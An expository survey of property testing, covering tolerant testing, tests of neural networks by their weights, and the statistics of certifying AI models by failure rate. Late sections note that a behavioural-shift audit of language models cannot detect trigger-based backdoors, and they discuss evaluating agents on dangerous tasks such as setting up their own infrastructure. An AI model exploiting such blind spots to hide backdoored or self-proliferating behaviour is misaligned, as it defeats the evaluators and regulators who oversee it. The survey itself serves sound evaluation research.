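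For a few kinds of function, a small distance makes the rare fault harmless. If a program f agrees with a linear function on all but one input in a billion, a user can get the correct value even on the bad input x. The user picks a random y, computes f(x + y) − f(y), repeats this with other random values of y, and takes a majority vote. The inputs x + y and y are each random, so each vote is wrong with probability at most two in a billion. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld called this self-correction. Self-correction depends on an exact relation between the outputs for different inputs, which most systems lack.

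A more general remedy is to change the distance. The tester can give each input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, instead of counting every input equally. The distance between two systems is then the total weight of the inputs on which they differ. If the weights are the frequencies of requests in use, a model's distance from one that never fails is its failure rate, the p of the earlier examples. A fault on a single very common request then adds a lot to the distance, and faults on requests that nobody makes add nothing.

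Weighting requests by frequency still gives little weight to rare requests that could do great harm. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns dangerous chemicals, and a model fails on 4% of these and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.004%, and 200 random requests would reveal a failure less than 1% of the time. If the tester gives dangerous chemicals half of the total weight because failures there do much more harm, the distance rises to 2%, and 200 requests drawn according to the new weights would reveal a failure about 98% of the time.

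This works because the tester knew in advance which requests were dangerous, but it can't protect against a fault in an unexpected place. The weights add up to 1, so however they are chosen, at most 100 inputs can have a weight of 1% or more. A test with ε = 1% can therefore pass a system whose only fault is on one of the other inputs. The guarantee depends on how well someone decides, before the test begins, which faults matter.

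### When nobody knows the weights

A tester may want a guarantee that covers how people will use a system without knowing the distribution of inputs they will give it. In *distribution-free testing*, the tester can sample inputs from this unknown distribution and can also try inputs it chooses. The test must work for any distribution.

Testing the all-zeros property this way needs no extra samples. The tester still draws 2/ε inputs from the distribution and checks each one, and the calculation is the same as before. A sample of real requests can therefore support a claim about a model's failure rate even if nobody can describe the distribution they come from.

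Unknown weights cause more trouble when a property concerns relations between inputs. The inputs that the tester draws may be unrelated, and related inputs that it chooses itself may carry no weight. One such property is that switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. Ron (2025) reports in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* that, for equal weights, Khot, Minzer and Safra found a test whose number of looks grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of bits. In the earlier survey, Ron describes a proof by Halevy and Kushilevitz that the number must grow exponentially when the weights are unknown.

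The increase does not occur for every property. For linear functions, a tester can first check linearity with all inputs weighted equally, then draw inputs from the unknown distribution and compare each output with its self-corrected value. Ron gives another example, the property that a sequence never contains k given symbols in a given order, whether or not other symbols come between them. About k/ε samples are enough under any distribution, and a tester that always accepts sequences with the property needs about that many even when all positions have equal weight.

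### Testing a neural network by reading its weights

All these tests of functions run the system and look at its outputs. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, December 2025) examines what a tester can learn by reading a small part of a neural network's internal description. The networks are simple, with n input nodes, each set to 0 or 1, and one layer of m hidden nodes. Each hidden node multiplies the inputs by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output node adds up the hidden nodes' results using its own weights, and the network outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. These weights are numbers inside the network, unrelated to the importance of inputs. Reading one weight counts as one query.

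The main property is that the network outputs 0 on every input. If an output of 1 meant "harmful", a network with this property would never do harm. Deciding exactly whether a network has it is NP-hard, even with access to all the weights.

Czumaj and Sohler use two distance parameters. A network is (ε, δ)-far from the constant-zero function if it still outputs 1 on more than a fraction δ of inputs after any change to at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer.

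The tester picks a few input and hidden nodes at random and reads the weights connecting them to one another and to the output. It slightly adjusts the threshold of this small network and checks whether the network outputs 0 on every input. The method works because any (ε, δ)-far network has an input that produces a large total at the output, of order εnm, and this total stays proportionally large when the tester keeps only a random sample of the nodes.

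The number of weights the tester reads depends on ε and the permitted error, but not on the size of the network or on δ, which can be as small as e^(−n/16). With 1,000 input nodes, this is less than 10⁻²⁷. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their tester recognizes as far from constant zero, although someone trying random inputs would need exponentially many on average before seeing a 1. Reading weights can therefore reveal some faults that are too rare for random trials to find.

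The number of queries is still large. It grows as 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors, and is already in the millions or more for ε = 10%. The results extend to more layers, but with ℓ hidden layers of equal width the exponent rises to 8ℓ. A tester that must never reject a network that always outputs 0 also needs a number of queries at least proportional to m, because if it reads too few weights, some choice of the unread ones would make the network output 0 on every input.

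The distance is also a poor measure of present danger, because it reflects how easily someone could repair the network. For example, a network with a million input nodes could output 1 when the first half of its inputs contains more ones than the second half, which happens for about half of all inputs. Half of its hidden nodes could count the ones in the first half and have an output weight of +1, while the rest count those in the second half and have an output weight of −1. Changing 1% of the output weights from +1 to −1 would make this network output 0 on practically every input. The original network is therefore close to the constant-zero function, so the definition allows a tester to pass it. Czumaj and Sohler's tester would probably reject it, because some inputs produce a very large total, but their guarantee doesn't require this. They prove that every sufficiently large network is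 close either to constant zero or to a network that outputs 1 on every input except all zeros.

Their definition gives all inputs equal weight. If δ instead refers to an unknown distribution of inputs, the number of queries must grow with the network's size. Czumaj and Sohler prove that for every constant k above 1, testing for the constant-zero function then takes at least on the order of n^(1 − 1/k) queries. For a million input nodes, this is about 1,000 queries for k = 2 and 100,000 for k = 6, ignoring constant factors.

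For k = 2, the proof compares two families of networks. Networks in the first family almost always compute constant zero. In the second, the input nodes are matched in pairs unknown to the tester, and the network outputs 1 when both nodes of a pair are on and all the others are off. The unknown distribution consists of exactly these inputs. Repairing one pair would require changing a number of weights proportional to m, and there are n/2 pairs, so the network is far from constant zero. But the weights look the same in both families until the tester reads weights from both nodes of a pair, which takes about √n queries. Drawing inputs from the distribution doesn't help a tester that makes fewer queries than this, because each input is a string of n bits with only two ones, and finding them requires reading much of the string.

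The bound limits testers who want to read less than one whole input. A tester who can run the network on a single input from the distribution will see it output 1.

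## Tolerant testing, from 2004

A standard property tester may reject an object with a single harmless flaw, and some testers almost always do. Ron gives an example for the binary-search test of whether a list is sorted. The list contains the numbers from 1 to a million in order, except that the largest has been moved from the end to the middle. Changing that one entry sorts the list again, so its distance from sorted is one in a million. But every search starts at the middle entry, finds the largest number there and continues in the left half, so it misses every value in the right half. Half of all searches fail, and a test that makes 200 of them is practically certain to reject the list.

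Scientists have the same problem with tests of exact agreement. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists compare data from particle colliders with the predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. The predictions come from simulators that are slightly wrong. If a test rejects exact agreement, the cause may be new physics or only an error in the simulator.

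### Two thresholds instead of one

In *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (2004), Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld replaced the single parameter ε with two, ε1 < ε2. A *tolerant tester* must accept every object within distance ε1 of the property and reject every object at distance ε2 or more, in each case with probability at least 2/3. The gap runs from ε1 to ε2, so its margin is ε2 − ε1. Standard testing is the special case ε1 = 0.

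If the property is that a list contains no faults, the distance is the share of faulty entries. A tolerant tester is then an ordinary inspection plan with p0 = ε1 and p1 = ε2, and the number of entries it must check follows the same inverse-square law. For other properties, the distance can be much harder to estimate.

A tolerant tester has to be allowed some false rejections. Goldreich (2016), in *Ramifications and related topics*, calls a version with one-sided error "quite useless". Suppose the tester has read at most ε1·n of the n entries. We can take any object that has the property and overwrite those entries with the values the tester read. The result is within ε1 of the property and matches everything the tester has read. A tester that must never reject such an object therefore has to read more than ε1·n entries before it can reject anything. For a million entries and ε1 = 1%, that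 is more than 10,000.

### Tolerant testing and measuring distance

Parnas and colleagues also defined *distance approximation*, in which the algorithm estimates the input's distance to the property instead of accepting or rejecting it. Ron shows that this task is essentially equivalent to tolerant testing.

In one direction, an algorithm that estimates the distance with an error of less than half the margin between ε1 and ε2 can be used as a tolerant tester. The tester accepts if the estimate is below the midpoint between ε1 and ε2, and rejects otherwise. Whenever the estimate is within that error, an object within ε1 gets an estimate below the midpoint and is accepted, and an object at ε2 or beyond gets one above it and is rejected.

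In the other direction, a tolerant tester that works for every pair ε1 < ε2 can be used to estimate the distance, which is between 0 and 1. The estimation algorithm first runs the tester with ε1 = 1/3 and ε2 = 2/3. If the tester accepts, the distance is below 2/3, and if it rejects, the distance is above 1/3, so either result eliminates a third of the interval. The algorithm repeats this step on the remaining interval, with thresholds one third and two thirds of the way along, until the interval is short enough, and then returns its midpoint.

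The remaining interval contains the true distance even when the object is in the gap. If the true distance is 0.3, the tester must accept in the first round, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.667. The thresholds in the second round are 0.222 and 0.444, so the object is in the gap and the tester may accept or reject. The remaining interval is 0 to 0.444 if it accepts and 0.222 to 0.667 if it rejects, and both contain 0.3.

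Ten rounds are enough to find the distance to within one percentage point. The narrowest margin in any round is about 0.9 points, and a majority vote over a few dozen runs in each round keeps the total chance of error below one third. Measuring a distance therefore takes only modestly more work than tolerant testing with a similar margin, so an efficient tolerant test for every threshold would also provide an efficient way to measure the distance.

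A tester with limited tolerance can still give a rough estimate of the distance. *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions* (2019) proves this for testers whose two thresholds must differ by some factor g. The algorithm runs the tester with ε2 = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the tester accepts at ε2 and rejects at ε2/2, the distance is between ε2/(2g) and ε2, which determines it to within a factor of 2g.

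### Why a standard tester can't just be reused

Running many searches and using the share that fail to estimate the distance doesn't make the binary-search test tolerant, because a nearly perfect list and a very bad one can have the same share of failures. Half of the searches fail in the list with the misplaced maximum, where the distance is one in a million, and also in the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, where the distance is one half.

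Parnas and colleagues estimate a different quantity, M. If we pick out pairs of entries that are in the wrong order, never using an entry twice, until no more pairs are available, M is the number of pairs. Sorting the list takes at least M changes, because at least one entry in each pair must change. Changing both entries in every pair is enough, because the remaining entries are already in the right order. The distance is therefore between M/n and 2M/n. M is 1 for the list with the misplaced maximum and n/2 for the list of swapped neighbours.

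We can estimate M without reading the whole list. Suppose we know the median value. The first half of the list contains exactly as many values above the median as the second half contains values at or below it, and any value in the first group is out of order with any value in the second. Sampling the first half estimates how many such pairs there are. The remaining pairs lie within one half or the other, so the algorithm can repeat the process on each half, avoiding entries it has already used. The resulting tester works for any ε1 with ε2 slightly above 2ε1, and the number of entries it reads grows only as a power of log n. Ron reports that this power was at first the seventh. One later group reduced it to about the first, and another removed the factor of two between the thresholds but needed a higher power.

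Some standard testers are slightly tolerant without any changes. Suppose a tester reads q entries, each equally likely to be any entry in the object. If the object differs from a perfect one in at most a 1/(10q) fraction of its entries, the tester has at most a 10% chance of reading a differing entry. When it reads none, it behaves as it would on the perfect object. It therefore accepts with probability at least 2/3 − 0.1, which repetition can raise back to 2/3. This tolerance shrinks as q grows. The all-zeros test, which reads 200 entries, tolerates one fault in 2,000. The argument doesn't cover the binary-search test, because every search reads the middle entry.

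### Properties for which tolerance is expensive

In *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, Fischer and Fortnow showed that tolerance can make an easy problem very hard. Their simplest example is a list of n − 1 copies of a function f from {1, …, n} to itself and one copy of its inverse g. A standard tester picks a random i, checks that f(g(i)) and g(f(i)) both equal i, and compares random entries in the copies of f. The number of checks it needs depends only on ε.

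Erasing g changes at most 1/n of the list, so a tolerant tester must still accept if f has an inverse, unless ε1 is extremely small. But it now has to determine from f alone whether any two inputs give the same output. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, with both members of each pair giving the same output. Then half of the values must change before f has an inverse, but a tester can't detect a problem until it reads both members of some pair. As with random samples of the list of swapped neighbours, the number of reads this takes grows at least as fast as √n.

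The entries in this example are numbers up to n. For lists of zeros and ones, Fischer and Fortnow replaced the inverse with a *probabilistically checkable proof of proximity*, an extra string that lets a tester confirm that a main string is close to having some property by reading only a few entries of each. The main string must be two palindromes in a row, which takes at least about √n queries to check without a proof. The list repeats the main string so many times that the proof takes up a negligible share of it. A standard tester can use the proof, but a tolerant tester can't rely on it because a list with a corrupted proof is still close to the property. Standard testing therefore takes a number of queries that depends only on ε, while tolerant testing takes at least n^c for some constant c above zero.

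The constant c is small because the proof is long. The main string must be repeated until it outweighs the proof, which makes the list much longer but no harder to test. *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) gives a property that is as hard as possible to test without a proof but has proofs barely longer than the string. Tolerant testing of the resulting lists takes almost n queries, or more precisely n divided by a power of log log n, of log log log n, or of any longer chain of logarithms one chooses. For a billion entries, log log n is about 5. The number of queries needed for standard testing still doesn't depend on n.

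Researchers built these properties to separate the two tasks, so they are weak evidence about properties that a tester would meet in practice. But a similar gap seems to exist for a natural property, whether a yes-or-no function of many bits depends on at most k of them. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, report that a standard tester needs about k log k + k/ε queries, whereas the best known tolerant tester uses a number that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of k. Tolerant testers that must choose all their queries in advance provably need a number of queries exponential in √k. For those that can choose each query after seeing earlier answers, nobody has ruled out a number of queries that is a fixed power of k, even with ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.49.

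### Properties for which tolerance is cheap

Tolerance takes little extra work when the distance is an average over small parts of the object, because sampling then measures it directly. Ron describes a simple algorithm by Marko and Ron for testing whether a graph is connected. A graph in c separate pieces needs c − 1 more edges to become connected, and dividing this by the maximum number of edges gives the distance. The pieces can be counted by assigning each point 1/s, where s is the number of points in its piece. The values in each piece add up to 1, so the total is c.

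The algorithm picks random points and explores the piece around each one until it has seen the whole piece or reached a size limit. It counts pieces above the limit as zero, which changes the estimate little because there can't be many of them. For a graph with a million points and at most four million edges, it only needs to pick about 5,000 points and explore at most about 100 points from each. The estimate is then within one percentage point of the true distance more than 95% of the time. The same amount of work is enough for a graph with a billion points and at most four billion edges.

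Ron reports a general theorem for dense graphs, proved by Fischer and Newman. If a standard tester for a graph property needs a number of queries that depends only on ε, the distance to the property can also be estimated with a number of queries that doesn't depend on the graph's size. The first upper bound on that number was a tower of exponents, and the best general bound in Ron's survey is doubly exponential in the number of queries for standard testing.

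Sometimes a standard test already needs many queries, and making it tolerant adds relatively few. *Exponential Quantum Advantage in Testing Fourier Dimensionality* (2026) considers functions that depend only on whether each of k sums of input bits is even or odd. It finds that tolerant testing of this property is no harder than standard testing, in contrast to functions that depend on k single bits. But an ordinary computer needs about 2^(k/2) queries for the tolerant test. *Tolerant Testing for Bipartiteness and Unique Games* (Yoshida, 2026) gives a tolerant test of whether the points of a graph can be split into two groups so that every edge joins one group to the other. For a fixed ε2, the test takes about √n + n/√m queries for n points and m edges, apart from logarithmic factors, and no tester can do much better. However, ε1 must shrink in proportion to 1/log n as the graph grows, which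 limits the test's tolerance.

| Property | Standard testing | Tolerant testing |
|---|---|---|
| A list contains no faults | 1/ε | 1/margin² |
| A graph with few edges per point is connected | 1/ε | 1/margin² |
| A sequence avoids k given symbols in order | k/ε | k²/margin² |
| A list of n different values is sorted | (log n)/ε | a power of log n |
| A function depends on at most k bits | k log k + k/ε | about 2^(k^(1/3)), best known |
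| Two palindromes in a row, with proof | depends only on ε | at least n^c |
| Hardest property with short proofs | depends only on ε | almost n |

The entries leave out constants and minor factors. In the first three rows, the work a tolerant tester must do grows as the margin narrows but does not depend on the size of the object.

### The price of tolerance for distributions

*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) establishes, up to a logarithmic factor, how many more samples a tester needs as ε1 rises from 0 in one important problem. The tester compares a source that produces one of n possible outcomes each time, with unknown probabilities p, to a known distribution q. The paper measures distance by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all outcomes and is twice the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.1, the probabilities that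 the two distributions give some event differ by 5 percentage points.

Apart from constant factors, the number of samples that is enough is

√n/ε2² + n · max{ε1/ε2², (ε1/ε2²)²}.

Every tester needs at least the number of samples given by the same expression with its second term divided by log n. The table shows the results for a million outcomes and ε2 = 0.1, leaving out the constants.

| ε1 | ε1/ε2² | Lower bound on samples | Upper bound on samples |
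|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 172,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.9 million | 25 million |

A tolerance of 0.001 is practically free, since about 100,000 samples are still the right order of magnitude. Earlier work had found free tolerance only up to ε2/√n, which is 0.0001 here. At ε1 = 0.05, the second term alone is between roughly 1.8 million and 25 million, so being fair to sources that are half as bad as the unacceptable ones multiplies the cost by at least 18. (Canonne and colleagues prove their algorithm correct only when ε1 is below some constant fraction of ε2. For thresholds closer together than that, older methods of estimating the distance take over.)

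The ratio ε1/ε2² divides a distance by the square of a distance because the algorithm squares deviations before adding them up. For each outcome, it takes the difference between the observed count and the count expected under q, squares it, subtracts what chance alone would contribute and scales the result. It then sums these values over all outcomes. An unacceptable source may have probabilities that are each off by only ε2/n. Squaring makes such small deviations tiny, so with m samples, where m is below n, the total is only sure to reach about m²ε2²/n. If an acceptable source's whole deviation falls on a few outcomes, the total can be as high as about mε1. To tell the two apart, the tester needs m²ε2²/n to exceed mε1, so m must be larger than n·ε1/ε2².

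When m is above n, the algorithm scales down outcomes with large deviations, and the highest total for an acceptable source becomes about m^(3/2)·ε1/√n. The same comparison then gives n(ε1/ε2²)², the other expression in the maximum. The first term of the formula comes from random scatter of about m/√n. The signal m²ε2²/n exceeds this scatter once m is above √n/ε2².

The position of the gap can therefore matter as much as its width. Thresholds of 0 and 0.1 have the same margin as thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15. By the formula, the first pair requires about 100,000 samples and the second between 400,000 and 5 million, even though the second pair's unacceptable sources are further from q. Failure rates are simpler because a single number describes each system, so a deviation can't be spread over many outcomes, which would make it harder to detect.

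The number of samples needed rises sharply as ε1 approaches ε2. For comparison with the uniform distribution, in which all outcomes are equally likely, Goldreich gives a bound of (n/log n)/(ε2 − ε1)² samples, again leaving out constants. With a million outcomes and ε2 = 0.1, the bound is about 29 million samples for ε1 = 0.05 and 720 million for ε1 = 0.09. The formula of Canonne and colleagues doesn't include this increase because their algorithm doesn't cover thresholds so close together.

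Kania and colleagues invert the result to find how wide the margin must be for a given number of samples. With a million outcomes, 100 million samples and distance measured by total variation, the margin must be about 0.3 percentage points when there is no tolerance, apart from constants and logarithms. It stays there up to a tolerance of 0.01 points, then grows with the square root of the tolerance. It reaches about 3 points at a tolerance of 1 point and 10 points at a tolerance of 10, where a tester might as well estimate the distance.

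They also find that tests which are equally good at checking exact agreement can differ in tolerance. In one standard model, the tester observes d quantities with random noise and must decide whether their true values are all close to zero, judged by the sum of their absolute values. The chi-squared test adds up the squares of the observations, and a simpler test adds up their absolute values. Both are optimal for exact agreement, but the simpler one has d^(1/4) times as much free tolerance, or ten times as much when d is 10,000. Much as before, this is because squaring exaggerates a harmless deviation that falls on one quantity.

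For many properties of distributions, if a standard tester needs Λ samples, about Λ² are enough for a tolerant one. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) shows this for properties that don't depend on how the outcomes are labelled, such as being uniform or having at most k possible outcomes. A standard tester with Λ samples hardly ever sees an outcome of probability well below 1/Λ² twice, so its result can't depend on the exact probabilities of such rare outcomes. A tolerant tester therefore only needs to learn the probabilities of the more common ones, of which there are at most about Λ². Uniformity comes close to this limit, since the number of samples needed rises from about √n for standard testing to about n/log n for tolerant testing.

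A promise about the unknown distribution can greatly widen the difference between the number of samples that standard and tolerant testing need. *Identity testing under label mismatch* (2021) assumes that the unknown distribution has exactly the same probabilities as the known one, but perhaps attached to different outcomes. Standard testing then needs only about log² n samples. Tolerant testing still needs nearly n, almost as many as without the promise.

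### Enough data but too little time

Sample and query counts can understate how hard tolerant testing is, because a tester also has to compute a verdict from the data. Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, show this for *halfspaces*, rules that label a point in d-dimensional space "yes" or "no" by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Many simple classifiers have this form. The tester must estimate, to within ε, how far a given labelling is from the nearest halfspace, for any distribution of points.

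About d/ε² labelled points are enough for tolerant testing, because the tester can find the halfspace that mislabels the fewest of them and report the share it mislabels. Standard testing only requires checking whether some halfspace labels every point correctly, which linear programming does quickly. But when some errors are allowed, the tester has to choose which points to mislabel, and the fastest known method takes about 1/ε^d steps.

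Ferreira Pinto and colleagues prove that much of this time is unavoidable if the widely used *k-SUM conjecture* is true. The conjecture concerns how long it takes to find k numbers in a collection that add up to zero. The proof turns each number into a pair of nearby points with opposite labels, arranged so that a halfspace can separate unusually many pairs only if some d + 1 of the numbers add up to zero. A fast way to estimate the distance would therefore find such numbers faster than the conjecture allows. Under the conjecture, the running time for a fixed d is at least about (1/ε)^((d+1)/2), with the exponent rounded up. For ε = 1% and d = 4, that is a million steps, compared with 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. For d = 10, it is a trillion steps, while the number of samples barely changes.

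### A tolerant test for changes in a language model

A company that keeps training a model after its safety evaluation may want to know whether the model's behaviour has changed. So may a regulator that has certified a model and can reach it only through its public interface. A test for any change would flag harmless ones, such as a new setting for how randomly the model picks its words. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that ignores changes below a chosen tolerance ε.

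The tester sends each prompt to both the original and the current model, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network φ converts the scores into bets. It trains on the earlier prompts to make φ(original score) − φ(current score) as large as possible on the next one, and its outputs must stay between −1/2 and 1/2. The tester starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and after each prompt multiplies it by

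(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε.

If the fortune ever reaches 20, the tester declares that the model has changed.

Richter and colleagues define the distance D between the two models' behaviour as the largest average of φ(original score) − φ(current score) that any permitted network can achieve. If D is at most ε, the fortune is multiplied on average by at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. A fortune that starts at 1, can't become negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the test runs.

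To try out the test, they took Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained five copies on groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. They set the lowest tolerance at 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings, and the highest at 0.076, the distance to a version trained to refuse less. They ran each test 24 times, with 4,000 samples per run. At the lowest tolerance, the test detected all five copies every time. It detected a copy less often as the tolerance rose towards that copy's estimated distance from the original, and alarms were rare beyond that point. For one copy, the test gave three false alarms in 24 runs at each of two tolerance settings. This is more than 5%, but a test with a true false alarm rate of 5% would give three or more in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

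In a second experiment, the score measured the quality of translations from English into Spanish and French. The tolerance was about 0.0072, the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test compared Llama3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, and detected a difference in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 samples.

Choosing a tolerance is hard because a distance of 0.0038 means little by itself. The distance depends on the scoring program and on which networks φ may be, so an auditor with a different network would need a different number. Setting the tolerance by a change that everyone accepts as harmless is a practical solution.

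The test has a tolerance but no gap, so it can limit only false alarms. If the network learns well enough, the test will eventually detect any model beyond the tolerance, but no fixed number of prompts is enough for every such model. The fortune grows on average by a factor of at most e^(D − ε) per prompt, so the chance of an alarm within N prompts is at most e^(N(D − ε))/20. With 4,000 prompts, a model that exceeds the tolerance by 0.0005 sets off the alarm at most 37% of the time. A regulator who took the lack of an alarm after 4,000 prompts as proof that a model is within the tolerance would be wrong about such a model more often than not.

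Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as *backdoors*, harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the two models' scores have the same distribution and D is zero, so the test can't detect the backdoor even with a tolerance of zero.

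## Certifying AI models by their failure rate, 2023 to 2026

Developers often test a language model's safety by sending it a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. Sometimes the model never complies, and the developer reports a clean record. Kaur uses the elevated and acceptable failure rates described earlier to work out how much such a record shows. The elevated rate p_u corresponds to p1, and the acceptable rate r·p_u to p0. The fraction r is typically one half, because safety reports most often claim that a new model has halved the rate of some harm.

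### How much a clean record shows

If the answers are independent, a model with the elevated rate gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ, and a model with the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − r·p_u)ⁿ. Kaur divides the first by the second to get the *likelihood ratio*

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)]ⁿ.

If Λ is 1, the clean record fits both models equally well and shows nothing. If it is 0.1, the record is ten times as likely to come from the acceptable model. Suppose the tester wants Λ to be at most τ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is close to −x for small x, gives

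n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p_u(1 − r)).

The denominator is the margin, p_u − r·p_u. With r fixed, the margin shrinks in proportion to the harm rate, so testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

With a suite of 520 prompts and r = 1/2, a model at an elevated rate of 1% averages about five harmful answers. It has a clean record, with no harmful answers, 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% for a model with half that rate. A clean record is therefore 14 times as likely from the better model. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, the two models average about half a harmful answer and a quarter of one. They have clean records 59% and 77% of the time, so a clean record hardly helps to tell them apart.

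Tests that allow some failures follow the same pattern. By the formula for inspection plans, keeping both errors at 5% takes about 3,100 answers to distinguish failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, and about 31,500 to distinguish 0.05% and 0.1%. If the margin is fixed at half a percentage point, however, lower rates take fewer answers to distinguish, because the count of a rarer failure varies less by chance. Distinguishing 10% from 10.5% takes about 39,800 answers, far more than distinguishing 0.5% from 1%. But a margin of half a point is impossible below a limit of 0.1%, so a rule about rare harm needs a narrower margin.

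The table gives Kaur's figures for r = 1/2.

| What a clean record should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be twice as likely from the acceptable model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Be 10 times as likely from the acceptable model | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
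| Be 100 times as likely from the acceptable model | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives τ from two judgments: how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to cause a needless delay, and the odds before the test that the model has the elevated rate. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01, the value in the last row.

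This criterion doesn't account for how often an acceptable model would pass. On 458 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has a 1% chance of a clean record, and a model with a 0.5% harm rate has a 10% chance. The second chance is ten times the first, as required, but a model at half the limit still fails nine times in ten. With r = 1/2, the acceptable model's chance of a clean record is always about τ, so a stricter standard of evidence makes it fail more often. The criterion is useful for weighing a clean record that a developer already has.

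A test with one failure can be evidence that a model has the lower of two failure rates. One harmful answer in 520 is about seven times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would usually give more. But when the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is 1.5 times as likely at 0.1%.

### Eight test suites

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used test suites. AdvBench has 520 prompts, HarmBench 400 and StrongREJECT 313, while the largest, a part of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight exceed the 299 prompts needed at a harm rate of 1%, but none reaches the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful responses 73% of the time on a suite the size of StrongREJECT, 59% on one the size of AdvBench and 12% on one of 2,100 prompts.

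Showing that one model is safer than another takes still more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A test using AdvBench would detect that difference 23% of the time, and one using the largest suite would detect it 59% of the time.

The harm rates in this audit are assumptions, and the only fact it uses about each suite is its size. Two of the suites don't measure compliance with harmful requests. XSTest uses safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what suites of a given size could establish, but it does not assess the quality of their prompts.

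For very rare harms, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging their test suites and rely on other evidence. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, a test with no failures less than doubles the odds that the model is acceptable.

A more demanding test can help by widening the gap between the failure rates of acceptable and unsafe models. Suppose a team of experts attacks a model for a week, and such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A fixed suite of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make the test informative, because if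 campaigns also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, they are only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model that is known to be unsafe. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

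### Testing near the limit

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies simulated-robot controllers that a buyer can run but can't inspect. A run fails if the robot misses its goal or breaks its safety limits too often. A controller passes if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. At 90% confidence, passing takes 45 runs if none fail, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In the last case the observed rate is 4.4%, and most of the runs are needed to show that the true rate isn't slightly above 5%.

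One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs. It didn't pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. The bound was that high partly because GS and colleagues used a stricter confidence level to allow for nine test conditions. At the same observed rate, about 16,000 runs would have been enough for it to pass.

They suggest adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. This saves work, but it breaks the guarantee if the tester keeps using the same table. Suppose a tester stops after 45 runs if there are no failures, and otherwise continues to 77, 105 and 132 runs, allowing one more failure each time. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time then passes about 20% of the time, twice the intended rate. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen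 before looking at the data. A tester who wants to decide along the way needs bounds that hold at every sample size at once, and these are somewhat wider.

### Tasks with several steps

An AI agent must succeed at several steps to complete a dangerous task such as setting up its own infrastructure. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators divide it into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state before each one. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with two of Google's Gemini models. On one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

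In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider what 40 failed runs with no successes show about an agent that can try many times. With 97.5% confidence, the agent's success rate at each milestone is at most 8.8%. An agent with that rate would pass all four milestones in a row about 6 times in 100,000.

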